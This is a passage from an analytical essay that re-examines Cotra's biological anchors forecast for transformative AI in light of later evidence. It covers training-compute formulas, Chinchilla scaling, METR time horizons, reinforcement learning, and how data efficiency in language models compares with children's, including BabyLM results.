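She gave the lifetime anchor a low weight because no transformative model existed and existing models learned inefficiently. In 2022 Google's PaLM gave some grounds for doubting both reasons. PaLM was capable enough to suggest that a different training method might have produced a far more capable model from the same compute and data. If so, companies may have had enough compute for transformative AI without knowing how to use it, and the absence of transformative AI was weak evidence about how much compute it required. PaLM could also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt,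 whereas earlier systems had needed a great many.

The point about learning from a few examples is weaker, because bees can do this too and nobody expects a network the size of a bee's brain to transform the economy. Cotra also noted in 2022 that the patterns models learn this way are ones a person would see almost at once. For example, a model already trained on English and French text has little to learn from a prompt with two English sentences and their French translations. She would have been more impressed by a model that could learn to play an unfamiliar video game decently within a few hours.

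The point about training methods was a good reason to weaken the preemptive update in 2022, when PaLM's 2.5e24 FLOP fell in the middle of the range that Cotra had cut. Since then, evidence from actual runs has largely replaced that update. The largest run of 2025 is equivalent to more than 1e27 FLOP at every rate of algorithmic progress considered so far. Its failure removes the whole range below that level, so how much Cotra had already cut no longer matters. The argument about methods now applies only to the chance that a run with enough compute fails because of its methods, which belongs in the correction for poor attempts.

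The preemptive update still matters for the starting weight. Cotra's 5% for the lifetime anchor already reflects the 30% of its probability that the cut removed. A forecaster can therefore make either of two consistent calculations:

- start from 5% and use the distribution after the cut;
- restore the weight to about 7% (5% divided by 0.7) and use the distribution before the cut.

Starting from 5% with the uncut distribution counts the same failure twice and makes the lifetime anchor's product of weight and chance 30% too low. The true error could be larger, because Cotra also cited the absence of a transformative model as a general reason to doubt the anchor, and nobody can work out how much of the 5% reflects that judgement.

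It would be the same mistake to count the dozens of models above 1e25 FLOP as separate pieces of evidence against the lifetime anchor. Under the simple rule, once a run of 1.2e29 FLOP has failed, every anchor's distribution starts above that level, so another failure of the same size changes nothing. Smaller runs add information only if they tried different methods, because that makes it less likely that the failures were due to poor attempts.

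### What the abilities of models can add

A forecaster updates on a model's abilities by multiplying each anchor's weight by its likelihood, which is the probability of seeing those abilities if that anchor is right, and then rescaling the weights so they sum to 1. Only the ratios between likelihoods matter, so even an impressive ability leaves the weights unchanged if it was equally probable under every anchor.

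For the same reason, an impressive result should change the forecasts only of people who did not expect it. A forecaster who accepts the original weights and already expects language models to do very well at short tasks has no reason to shorten the forecast when they do. If people can predict that next year's models will shorten their forecasts, they should shorten them now. Asking people why a result has not changed their minds makes sense only after finding out what they expected.

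The anchors give little help with the likelihoods because they estimate how much compute is enough but don't predict what a model with a hundredth or a millionth of that amount could do. Cotra acknowledged in 2022 that she was unsure what her framework implied for near-term progress. She compared the problem to asking how well a mouse could program if its ancestors had been bred for programming over millennia.

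She had run into this difficulty earlier, when she explained to Filan why she preferred biology to extrapolating from the abilities of past systems. Forecasters could track AI's progress by the share of jobs it automates (0.1%, then 1%, then 10%), by the animals it matches (a bee, then a fish, a bird and a primate), or by comparison with a child's development. Each scale gives a different idea of how far a given model has to go, and she found that forecasters tended to be overconfident about the one they had chosen. The anchors avoid this problem by measuring compute instead of ability, but using abilities to reweight them brings it back.

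Two sets of invented likelihoods show how much the update depends on the way ability grows with compute. Suppose a model trained with the equivalent of 1.2e29 FLOP completes many tasks that take a skilled person an hour or more, but does not transform the economy. Under "steady growth", ability rises evenly with each order of magnitude of compute, so a model twelve orders of magnitude below the requirement should be hardly more capable than an insect. Under "late abilities", a model can do a great deal even when it is far below the requirement, and most of the compute goes toward a few remaining skills, such as learning something new over several months.

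| Anchor | Weight after the failed run | Likelihood, steady growth | New weight | Likelihood, late abilities | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1.6% | 0.6 | 3.6% | 0.6 | 2.1% |
| Short horizon | 17.9% | 0.6 | 40.4% | 0.6 | 23.3% |
| Genome | 10.6% | 0.3 | 12.0% | 0.5 | 11.5% |
| Medium horizon | 32.2% | 0.3 | 36.3% | 0.5 | 35.0% |
| Long horizon | 16.2% | 0.1 | 6.1% | 0.4 | 14.0% |
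| Evolution | 10.8% | 0.02 | 0.8% | 0.3 | 7.0% |
| All of these are too low | 10.8% | 0.02 | 0.8% | 0.3 | 7.0% |

The two forecasters saw the same model and started from the same weights, but one ends with 0.8% on the evolution anchor and the other with 7%. Both lower the evolution anchor and raise the short-horizon anchor. In both cases, the lifetime anchor recovers some of the weight it lost but does not get back to 5%, because the short-horizon anchor fits the model's abilities equally well and started with far more weight.

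Updating again for every new benchmark could also exaggerate the effect. In the "late abilities" case, the evidence favors the short horizon over evolution by two to one. Five independent results of that strength would favor it by 32 to one. But if all five benchmarks measure much the same ability, the ratio should stay close to two to one.

### A test with long tasks

An observation is good evidence for reweighting only if it is clearly more likely under some anchors than others. Skill at short tasks does not qualify, since models could become excellent at them early under any of the neural-network anchors. The anchors differ more in what they predict for long tasks. In 2022, readers of Cotra's report proposed testing whether models trained on short tasks can learn long ones with little extra training.

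If a model trained mainly to predict the next word can plan and carry out several days of work with little further training, that would support the short-horizon and lifetime anchors. If the model first has to practice on a great many full-length tasks, the medium- and long-horizon anchors should gain weight.

Cotra had described a narrower experiment to Filan when he asked what new information would change her weights. Her example was a puzzle game like *Baba Is You*, in which good players might take an hour to solve a level and get no score until they reach the goal. A researcher would train a model on many such levels and check whether the compute used fits an effective horizon of half an hour to an hour. Making enough levels would probably be the hardest part. If training took much less compute than that horizon implies, Cotra would put a lot more weight on the short horizon, whatever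 the explanation inside the model.

The difference should be large enough to notice even if the measured compute is off by a factor of two or three. In her method, training compute rises in proportion to the horizon length, so a half-hour horizon requires 1,800 times as much compute as a one-second horizon.

If long-term planning required little beyond short-term competence, we might expect evolution to have turned bees and mice into general planners. Human designs also tend to be less efficient than natural ones, so a route to general intelligence that took little compute would be a striking exception. But evolution worked under limits that engineers do not face, so engineers may be able to do better here. A model that can do every short step of a project might also be able to keep a train of thought going and check its own progress, in which case a long task is mostly a sequence of short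 ones.

The test is harder to apply outside a controlled experiment. It requires transfer from short tasks to long ones to take less compute than expected. The original forecast already allowed for some transfer, but nobody wrote down in 2020 how much to expect. Developers also train recent models directly on longer tasks and rarely publish how much compute this takes. Without that figure, an outsider can see that a model completes long tasks but not whether it learned to do so with little compute.

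Measurements of finished models can also mislead. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, publishes time horizons that measure the length of task a trained model can complete, while Cotra's effective horizon length concerns feedback during training. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses METR's time horizons to rule out the anchor with a horizon of seconds, arguing that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are not transformative. But a model that learned mostly from next-word prediction and can now work for hours would be evidence *for* a short effective horizon. The same measurement can therefore raise or lower the short-horizon anchor's weight, depending on how the developer trained the model.

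## The neural-network anchors: model size, data and horizon length

The three neural-network anchors use the same formula with different horizon lengths. New evidence on every input has appeared since 2020. The findings on data raise the compute requirement, while the small size of current models is a reason to lower it by about as much. Any shift of weight among the three anchors therefore depends mainly on horizon length.

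### The formula

Cotra calculates training compute as

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *D*, with *D* = *K* × *P*^0.8,

where

- *F* is the computation the model performs per subjective second;
- *H* is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds;
- *D* is the number of data points, each one horizon long;
- *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* is a constant fitted to existing models.

Cotra set *F* at 1e16 FLOP per second, ten times the brain's rate, and derived the parameter count *P* from it. An ordinary network performs between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time it runs. To keep pace with a person, it would have to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second, judging by how often synapses fire, how fast people read and how quickly they react. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 1e16 FLOP per second would have between 1e13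 and 1e17 parameters. She chose 3e14, toward the low end, because a model with fewer parameters needs less data and researchers would try to keep the number down.

The exponent of 0.8 was a compromise. Theory mostly suggested 1, meaning that data should grow in proportion to parameters. Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had found 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure, and *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) had found 1.39 across a wider set of tasks.

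For a model with 3e14 parameters, the median in Cotra's report, as readers quote it, is about 2.2e13 data points. The short-horizon anchor has a median horizon of 32 seconds, so

1e16 × 32 × 2.2e13 ≈ 7e30 FLOP,

which is close to her stated median of 1e31.

GPT-3 provides a check on the figure of 2.2e13 data points. It had 1.75e11 parameters and learned from about 1e11 subjective seconds of text. Scaling that amount of data up to a model with 3e14 parameters, with an exponent of 0.8, gives 3.9e13 data points, which is within a factor of two of the original figure.

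The formula fits other estimates in the report less well. With the same inputs, it gives 7e33 FLOP for the medium horizon, where Cotra's median is 3e34, and 7e36 for the long horizon, where her median is 1e38. She combined whole probability distributions, and the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians.

She also used a much larger constant, 1,700, in a worked example estimating the cost of training a model to pick up a new video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a model of 3e9 parameters running at 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, a horizon of one hour, and 1,700 × *P*^0.8 data points. She got 2e25 FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices. (The printed formula uses 1e11 in place of *P*, but only 3e9 gives her result.) For a model with 3e14 parameters, the same constant implies 6.5e14 data points and a short-horizon requirement of 2e32 FLOP, which may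 be why Epoch AI gives that anchor a median of 1e32. Each median was therefore uncertain by about an order of magnitude before any new evidence.

### Data

The exponent relating training data to model size was the first input to change. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. They found that the two should grow in equal proportion, which means an exponent of 1.

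DeepMind tested the rule on a model called Chinchilla. It used as much compute as the company's earlier model Gopher, but it had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and learned from four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on most tasks. It learned from 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 20 per parameter, while GPT-3 learned from fewer than two per parameter.

Jacob Hilton worked out what this meant for the anchors in a reply to *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a post by the blogger nostalgebraist (2022) that shared the paper on the AI Alignment Forum. If a transformative model is 100,000 times larger than current ones, changing the exponent from 0.8 to 1 multiplies its training compute by 100,000^0.2, or ten.

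The full correction is larger, because the models Cotra extrapolated from were also trained on too little text for their size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3e14 parameters needs 6e15 tokens. At about three tokens per subjective second, that is 2e15 data points at a one-second horizon, about 90 times the original 2.2e13. If the number of data points stays the same at longer horizons, as the formula assumes, the short-horizon requirement rises from 7e30 to about 6e32 FLOP.

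Cotra accepted the direction of this correction in 2022. She starts from a model of a certain size and works out how much data it needs, so a finding that large models need more data raises her estimate.

Several readers thought she had it backwards. Developers could still train models the old way, so finding a better way can only reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same compute, so matching Gopher would have taken less. On this view, the mistake is to keep the model as large as a brain. An animal can double its training data only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, and evolution may have made brains larger than an engineer would. With enough data, a much smaller network might do as well.

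A good reply is that larger models learn more from each new example. If a transformative model has to learn unfamiliar things quickly, a small model with very long training may not be enough, even if it matches a large one on familiar tasks. People also choose what to study and learn it in a sensible order, so a rule derived from text in random order may be a poor guide to the best size for a brain.

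On balance, the readers have the stronger case. Cotra's weights concern the smallest amount of compute that would work, and a better training method cannot raise that minimum. The data requirement rises 90-fold only if the model must have 3e14 parameters. At a one-second horizon, her original inputs come to 2.2e29 FLOP. Under the Chinchilla rule, and assuming the usual six FLOP per parameter per token, a developer with that much compute would choose about 4e13 parameters, a seventh of Cotra's figure. That model would still need about 55 times as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B, so a shortage of text could push developers back toward larger models.

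### Model size

No leading developer of closed models publishes their size, but Llama 3.1-405B provides one firm point of comparison. It uses about two FLOP per parameter for each token, or about 8e11 FLOP per token. At three or four tokens per subjective second, *F* is around 3e12 FLOP per subjective second, less than 1/3,000 of Cotra's 1e16.

Grok 4's training run, the largest known, used 5e26 FLOP. If xAI had spent all of it on predicting text, with 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 2e12 parameters and use roughly 1e13 FLOP per subjective second. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the compute went to other kinds of training and developers often train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run. Even 1e13 is a hundredth of Cotra's estimate for the human brain.

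By Cotra's comparison with animals, such models lie between a mouse and a small fraction of a person. Yet the best of them can complete software tasks that take a skilled person most of a working day, so they fit her scale much less well than GPT-3 did.

Part of the explanation is that *F* leaves out the long chains of reasoning that recent models write. If a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B writes 100,000 tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, it performs about 2e13 FLOP for each second of the person's work. That is still 50 times less than the 1e15 estimated for the brain. The brain's rate could also be lower, since Carlsmith's range goes down to 1e13. Or text and code may be unusually easy for networks, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about jobs that involve other skills.

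Small changes in *F* have large effects on the training compute required, because a smaller model also needs less data. Without the tenfold allowance for inefficient networks, *F* is 1e15 and *P* is 3e13, and the short-horizon requirement falls from 7e30 to 1.1e29 FLOP. The largest run of 2025 was almost exactly that size in 2020-equivalent FLOP, if algorithms improved threefold a year.

The corrections for model size and data nearly cancel. With *F* at 1e15 and 20 tokens per parameter, the short-horizon requirement is about 6e30 FLOP, compared with 7e30 originally. Both corrections apply equally to all three horizons, so they give no reason to prefer one horizon over another, and Cotra's medians can stand for now.

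### Horizon length in training

The effective horizon length is much harder to measure than model size or data, and it can be far shorter than the task. A game of *Dota 2* lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI used a horizon of about two minutes to train a system that beat strong human players. The system was so good at fast combat that its mediocre long-term strategy hardly mattered.

In theory, reinforcement learning should need more compute at longer horizons, because a longer delay before a reward makes it harder to tell which actions earned it. The number of attempts needed grows roughly in proportion to the delay. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* accepts this for simple training methods but doubts that forecasters can use it to calculate the compute for a transformative model. Developers can do most of the training on short tasks and only a little on long ones, so a forecaster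 who applies the full task length to the whole run will overestimate the total. Someone learning to run a company gets much of the useful feedback within hours or days, but nobody knows how to break the job into separate lessons.

Most training therefore mixes horizons, and *H* is an average over all the data points. Cotra described three ways the average might come out:

- Prediction dominates. The model learns nearly everything it needs by predicting what comes next, and longer skills need little further training. *H* stays close to a second.
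- Long tasks dominate. If even 1% of the data points must last a year, the average is at least 1% of a year, or three and a half days.
- Each timescale needs a fixed share of the data points left over by the shorter ones. If that share is 80%, *H* is about 15 minutes. If it is 20%, *H* is 4.4 years.

The third view shows that the question was so hard to settle because two plausible values for an unmeasured number put the answer at opposite ends of the scale.

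### Horizon length in performance

METR's time horizon describes finished models, not their training. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives models the same tasks, and fits a curve to find the task length, in human time, at which a model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Date | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
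| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluation) | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and METR's March correction lowers recent ones by up to 20%. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). METR added Claude Mythos Preview in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), where it warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR did not consider its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, and GPT-6 Astra appears to have no public figure.

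The time horizon thus grew at least 270-fold in three years. In METR's January table, it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* rejects the anchor with a horizon of seconds. It also doubts the one with a horizon of years, arguing that people can split most projects into shorter pieces. It suggests that the average employee of an AI company may stay less than a year, so a chain of people with short horizons can do valuable work. It also cites a guess by the AI Futures team that AI would seriously begin to improve itself at a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months. It concludes that if this guess is right, all three anchors missed by at least an order of magnitude.

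These are sensible points about what a transformative model must be able to do, but a model trained with a short effective horizon could still have a time horizon of months.

For a model with as many parameters as Llama 3.1-405B, Cotra's formula gives about 1.1e11 data points. If each lasted 3.6 hours, the length of task that GPT-5 completes half the time, the model would need roughly 1.4e15 subjective seconds of experience. That is some 4e15 tokens, nearly 300 times the text that Meta used for Llama 3.1. OpenAI has not said how much experience GPT-5 had, and better algorithms since 2020 should have reduced the number of data points needed. But GPT-5 is unlikely to have practiced on anything like that many full-length tasks, so much of its skill at long tasks probably came from shorter ones.

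This supports the short horizon, and the medium horizon over the long one. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because completing half of a set of software tasks is a much lower standard than transforming the economy. The remaining skills may be those that need long training.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also argues that the choice of horizon hardly matters, because the high and low anchors cancel out and the most plausible one lies near the middle. That is fair for the median but not for the chance of early arrival, since the short and long anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart. Even if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the rate the post takes from Epoch AI's data, a developer would need almost seven years to get from the short anchor to the long one.

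### Reinforcement learning

The best argument against giving more weight to the short horizon is that developers now rely less on prediction. Since 2024 they have put a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning, often on whole tasks. If models' skill at long tasks comes from this training, METR's results may reflect longer horizons.

Reinforcement learning also yields little information for the compute it uses. A model predicting text gets feedback on every token, but one that writes 100,000 tokens to solve a problem and learns only whether the answer was right gets at most one bit of information. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that this makes reinforcement learning a very inefficient way to continue improving models. Cotra multiplies by *H* for a similar reason, since a longer wait for feedback means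 more computation for each lesson.

But changing the anchor would take an enormous amount of reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer spends half of a model's training compute on predicting text, with a horizon of one second, and half on tasks that take an hour. There are 3,600 predictions for every task, so the average horizon is only about two seconds. This matches the formula, where doubling *H* doubles the training compute, just as adding the hour-long tasks did. To reach the medium range, which starts at 1,000 seconds, the developer would have to spend 99.9% of the compute on hour-long tasks.

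So a run that divides its compute evenly between prediction and long tasks still clearly fits the short-horizon anchor. The medium-horizon anchor requires training on long tasks to use roughly a thousand times as much compute as prediction, or more. That could still happen if developers find that further training on prediction adds little, but there is no public evidence that they are close to that point.

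In 2020, Cotra suggested that developers could train a model to carry out short steps of reasoning, combine many steps to reach a difficult decision, and then train the model to produce that decision directly. DeepMind had used a similar method for its game-playing system AlphaZero. Some recent models do something similar with mathematics and code, reasoning in writing before they answer and then learning from their successful attempts. Epoch gives this kind of success as a reason to lean toward shorter horizons.

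The method depends on knowing which attempts succeeded, which is easy to check for a proof or a program that has to pass tests but much harder for a business plan or a new line of research. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can score, so its time horizons may overstate what models can do on other kinds of task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish a general weakness, though they are what we would expect if long training had improved the checkable parts of research more than the judgement.

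### Cotra's revision in 2022

How much this weakness matters depends on what a model must do to be transformative. Cotra changed her mind about that in 2022, when she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Three of her changes concern the neural-network anchors.

Her most important change was to require less of the model. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, including most scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because this would speed up progress and soon produce models that could do the rest. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI researchers that made the field ten times faster could reduce that to one year. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating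 all of them, and perhaps a shorter horizon.

She also came to think that the first transformative models might not need to learn new skills as quickly as people do. In 2020, the need for that ability had been her main reason for expecting a long horizon. She had not seen evidence that training it would take less compute than she had thought. Instead, she now argued that a model could speed up AI research while staying close to what it had seen in training. Models have a great deal of code to learn from, and a program shows most of the reasoning behind it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation.

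Finally, she gave substantial weight to a new anchor she called "GPT-N", a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain. Its horizon is about one subjective second, compared with a median of 32 seconds for the original short-horizon anchor. The new anchor allows for some reinforcement learning, as long as that needs far less data than prediction.

Some readers objected that AI research depends on computing power as well as people. They argued that even researchers who cost nothing would have to wait for their experiments to run, and that simple methods with a lot of compute had produced much of the recent progress on benchmarks. If they are right, automating the research would speed up progress by much less than a factor of ten, and the bar would move back toward Cotra's original one.

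With her 2020 inputs, the GPT-N anchor has a central requirement of 2.2e29 FLOP. Assuming threefold algorithmic progress, the largest known run of 2025 reaches about half of that, and if effective compute kept growing about tenfold a year, runs in 2026 would exceed the requirement. This makes GPT-N the easiest of the neural-network anchors to test. Unless one of the 2026 models is transformative, some of the weight on a one-second horizon should move toward longer horizons within the short range.

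### Moving the weights

Skill at long tasks is the evidence that best separates the three horizons. We should expect it under the short horizon, where a model learns most of what it needs from prediction and short practice. It is less expected under the medium horizon and much less under the long one, though it is possible under both. Reasonable relative likelihoods for short, medium and long are therefore 3 to 2 to 1. The ratio of 3 between short and long is the geometric mean of the 1.5 and 6 implied by the two invented forecasters in the previous section.

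The table applies these likelihoods while keeping the three anchors' total at 65%. The last column also accounts for the failure of a run equivalent to 1.2e29 FLOP, which counts mainly against the short horizon.

| Anchor | Cotra's weight | After the evidence on long tasks | After the failed run as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 20% | 29% | 26% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 29% | 31% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 7% | 8% |

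The long horizon loses about half its weight, mostly to the short horizon, and the medium horizon still has the most weight. Cotra had expected a shift of this kind in 2020, when she wrote that methods for shortening horizons would take years to develop and that a more accurate model would raise the probability of short horizons over time.

Lowering the weight on the long-horizon anchor much further would be a mistake on present evidence. METR's tasks cover work that takes hours, while the case for a long horizon rests on learning unfamiliar skills over months. If a transformative model needs that ability and developers can teach it only through practice over equally long periods, most of the training compute is still to come.

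## How much more data models use than people

Recent open models learn from at least 30,000 times as many words as a person takes in by age 20, and from millions of times as many as some five-year-olds have heard. This gap is one reason for the lifetime anchor's low weight. The gap is much smaller for particular skills, such as English grammar, because a model can learn them from far less text than developers use. If sight counts as data, a child may take in more than a model does.

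### Counting words

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives rough bounds on how much language a person takes in. A child hears about a million words a month where people talk a lot, or 60 million by age five, and about a tenth as many where people talk little. By age 20, someone from a talkative home who also reads two or three books a week may have taken in 400 million words, while someone who heard little speech and does not read may have taken in only 30 million.

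Frank compared these figures with the training data of GPT-3 and Chinchilla and found a gap of three to five orders of magnitude. His figure for GPT-3, 500 billion tokens, is the size of the dataset OpenAI assembled, but OpenAI trained the model on about 300 billion tokens. Developers have since used much more text. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained its open model Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025. Four tokens make about three English words, so these totals are about 1.2e13 and 2.7e13 words.

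| Person | Words heard or read | Llama 3.1-405B used | Qwen3 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 5, little speech | 6 million | 2,000,000 times as many | 4,500,000 times as many |
| Aged 5, much speech | 60 million | 200,000 times | 450,000 times |
| Aged 20, little speech, no reading | 30 million | 400,000 times | 900,000 times |
| Aged 20, much speech and reading | 400 million | 30,000 times | 70,000 times |

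The low word counts are the better guide to how much data a human learner *needs*, because, as Frank points out, even a child who hears little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

Cotra's units give a smaller ratio. At three tokens per subjective second, Llama 3.1-405B processed about 5e12 subjective seconds of text, or 5,000 lifetimes of 1e9 seconds each, compared with 100 lifetimes for GPT-3. This calculation treats a lifetime as 32 years of nonstop reading. No one reads that much, but the brain also computes when it isn't taking in language, so this is the ratio that matches the compute in the lifetime anchor.

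None of these ratios measures sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Much of a model's training text covers languages, programming and specialist subjects that no single person learns. Frank notes that researchers also tend to test models on hard reasoning problems and children on simple tasks with plenty of help. He expects some gap to remain even with matched tests, because adults pass most of the tests that researchers set for models despite having heard and read far fewer words.

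### Counting sight and sound

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2024 that a young child takes in more data than the largest language models. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun counted two million nerve fibers from the two eyes, each carrying about ten bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2e6 × 10 ≈ 1e15 bytes.

A collection of 1e13 tokens, at two bytes each, holds 2e13 bytes, so the child's total is 50 times larger. In later talks LeCun used a rate of about one byte per fiber per second, which lowers the child's total to 1e14 bytes. That is only slightly more than Qwen3's training text at two bytes per token.

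Sound adds little data. Two channels of CD-quality audio carry about 0.18 megabytes a second, which is less than 1% of LeCun's first rate for vision and 9% of his second.

These are raw totals, and most of what the eyes send is repetition. A child looking around a room sees almost the same picture from one second to the next, and nobody knows how much of the signal is new. If one byte in 50 is new, LeCun's larger figure for the child shrinks to his figure for text. If one in a thousand is new, the child receives 1e12 new bytes, a twentieth of the text. Text is repetitive too, but writers leave out most of what they see and hear, so a byte of text probably contains more worth learning.

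Children born blind receive none of the visual data in LeCun's total, yet blind children learn language largely without difficulty, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). So sight cannot be what lets children learn a language from so few words. A weaker version of the argument could still hold, because blind children still hear and touch things.

Deaf-blind learners seem to rule out even more, but the best-known case is ambiguous. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language through touch and earned a university degree. But by 19 months she had already had about 40% of the visual experience in LeCun's four years. Her case shows that a person can learn a great deal of language without further sight or hearing, but not how much the early months contributed.

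Sight may matter more for knowledge of physical objects, which a text-only model has to infer from descriptions.

### Training on a child's share of words

A better way to measure sample efficiency is to train a model on about as many words as a child hears and test what it has learned. Researchers have done this since 2023 in an annual competition, the BabyLM Challenge. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*. The organizers supply a collection of mostly speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and encyclopedia articles in simple English, but entrants may assemble their own.

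Two of the tests, BLiMP and GLUE, are used every year. BLiMP consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. GLUE tests language understanding with tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and entrants may give their models extra training on each task.

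The table gives some first-round results from *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). OPT-125M is an ordinary small model that the organizers trained for comparison, ELC-BERT won both tracks, and Llama 2 is a large model from Meta.

| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 10 million words | 63% | 62% |
| OPT-125M | 100 million words | 75% | 70% |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80% | 74% |
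| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85% | 78% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 84% |

ELC-BERT matched Llama 2 on grammar with about 15,000 times fewer words. That ratio exaggerates the saving, because Llama 2 probably learned grammar early and most of its training went to other things. Comparing small models is safer. ELC-BERT trained on 10 million words beat the ordinary model trained on 100 million on both tests, so better methods cut the data needed more than tenfold.

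The best model of the first round was about 3% below people on BLiMP. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. It scored 86.1% after training on 100 million words, within 2.5 points of the human score, and 81.2% after training on 10 million. The organizers had removed test questions containing words that were rare in the small training collection, so these scores cover only familiar vocabulary.

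Early entrants could also train on the same text as many times as they liked, and more passes helped, but no child hears the same sentence hundreds of times. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a new limit for the 2025 round, equivalent to ten passes over the full word allowance. Even with this limit, the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track averaged 58.3, while an ordinary GPT-2 model trained on 100 million words averaged 55.4. The winning method trained the model to fill in hidden words and hid the hardest ones more often.

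Progress on the larger track has been slower. GPT-BERT, retrained under the new limit as a baseline, scored up to 63.0 on the same average, while the best new entry reached 58.4. Many entrants tried to arrange the text in a helpful order, such as simple to complex, but the most successful entries changed the model's design or what it had to predict. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the 2026 round adds a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. The round's results do not appear to be public yet.

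### Cotra's first test

In 2022 Cotra described two results that would persuade her that machine learning was approaching human sample efficiency. One was good performance on language tasks by a model trained on no more words than a person encounters in a lifetime. BabyLM's limit of 100 million words is stricter, since a keen reader encounters that many well before the age of 20.

The BabyLM models come close to passing her test on grammar but fail it on most other things. In the 2024 round, they scored near chance on questions about how the world works. On GLUE, the 2025 models still scored below both people and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Charpentier and colleagues gave an award to a study of conversational rules, such as saying as much as the listener needs and no more. In that study, models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million but fell well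 short of children.

The models' most important failure was at in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to prompt the models instead of training them further for GLUE, but found that models trained on so little text could not learn reliably this way. They cite Catherine Olsson and others, who found that the internal mechanisms needed for in-context learning develop only after a model has seen 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

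That finding lets us compare models and people on one ability instead of on total data. In tokens, 2.5 to 5 billion is about 20 to 40 times the BabyLM limit, and between 30 and 600 times what Frank's five-year-olds, who can already reason flexibly about new tasks, have heard. The second gap is large, but thousands of times smaller than the gap in total words. It is probably an underestimate, because a model with the basic mechanism may still be much worse than a child at using it.

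### Pictures, teachers and extra compute

Adding pictures has not helped the BabyLM entrants. In 2024, no entry in the track for text and images beat the organizers' own models, and in 2025 the track's only entry scored below them.

A single child's recordings were enough for a narrower skill. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a model on video from a camera that a boy named Sam had worn at intervals as a baby and toddler. According to *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*, they used still frames from 61 hours of footage, paired with transcripts of nearby speech. The model learned to match many words to pictures, even though the speech was often not about anything in view. Given a word and four pictures, it chose correctly about 62% of the time. OpenAI's CLIP scored 67%, but it had learned from 400 million captioned images, over 10,000 times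 the number of utterances in Sam's recordings (about 37,500). Matching words to pictures is, however, a small part of knowing a language.

Some methods save data only if you leave out the data used to train a second model. In the 2025 BabyLM round, one team had a small model complete stories while a Llama model scored the results. With fewer than a million tokens of this practice, the small model improved at telling coherent stories and keeping track of objects by about as much as it would have from 100 million tokens of ordinary text. This hundredfold saving doesn't include the trillions of tokens used to train the Llama model. Frank's example of TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by a language model, likewise leaves out the data used to train that language model.

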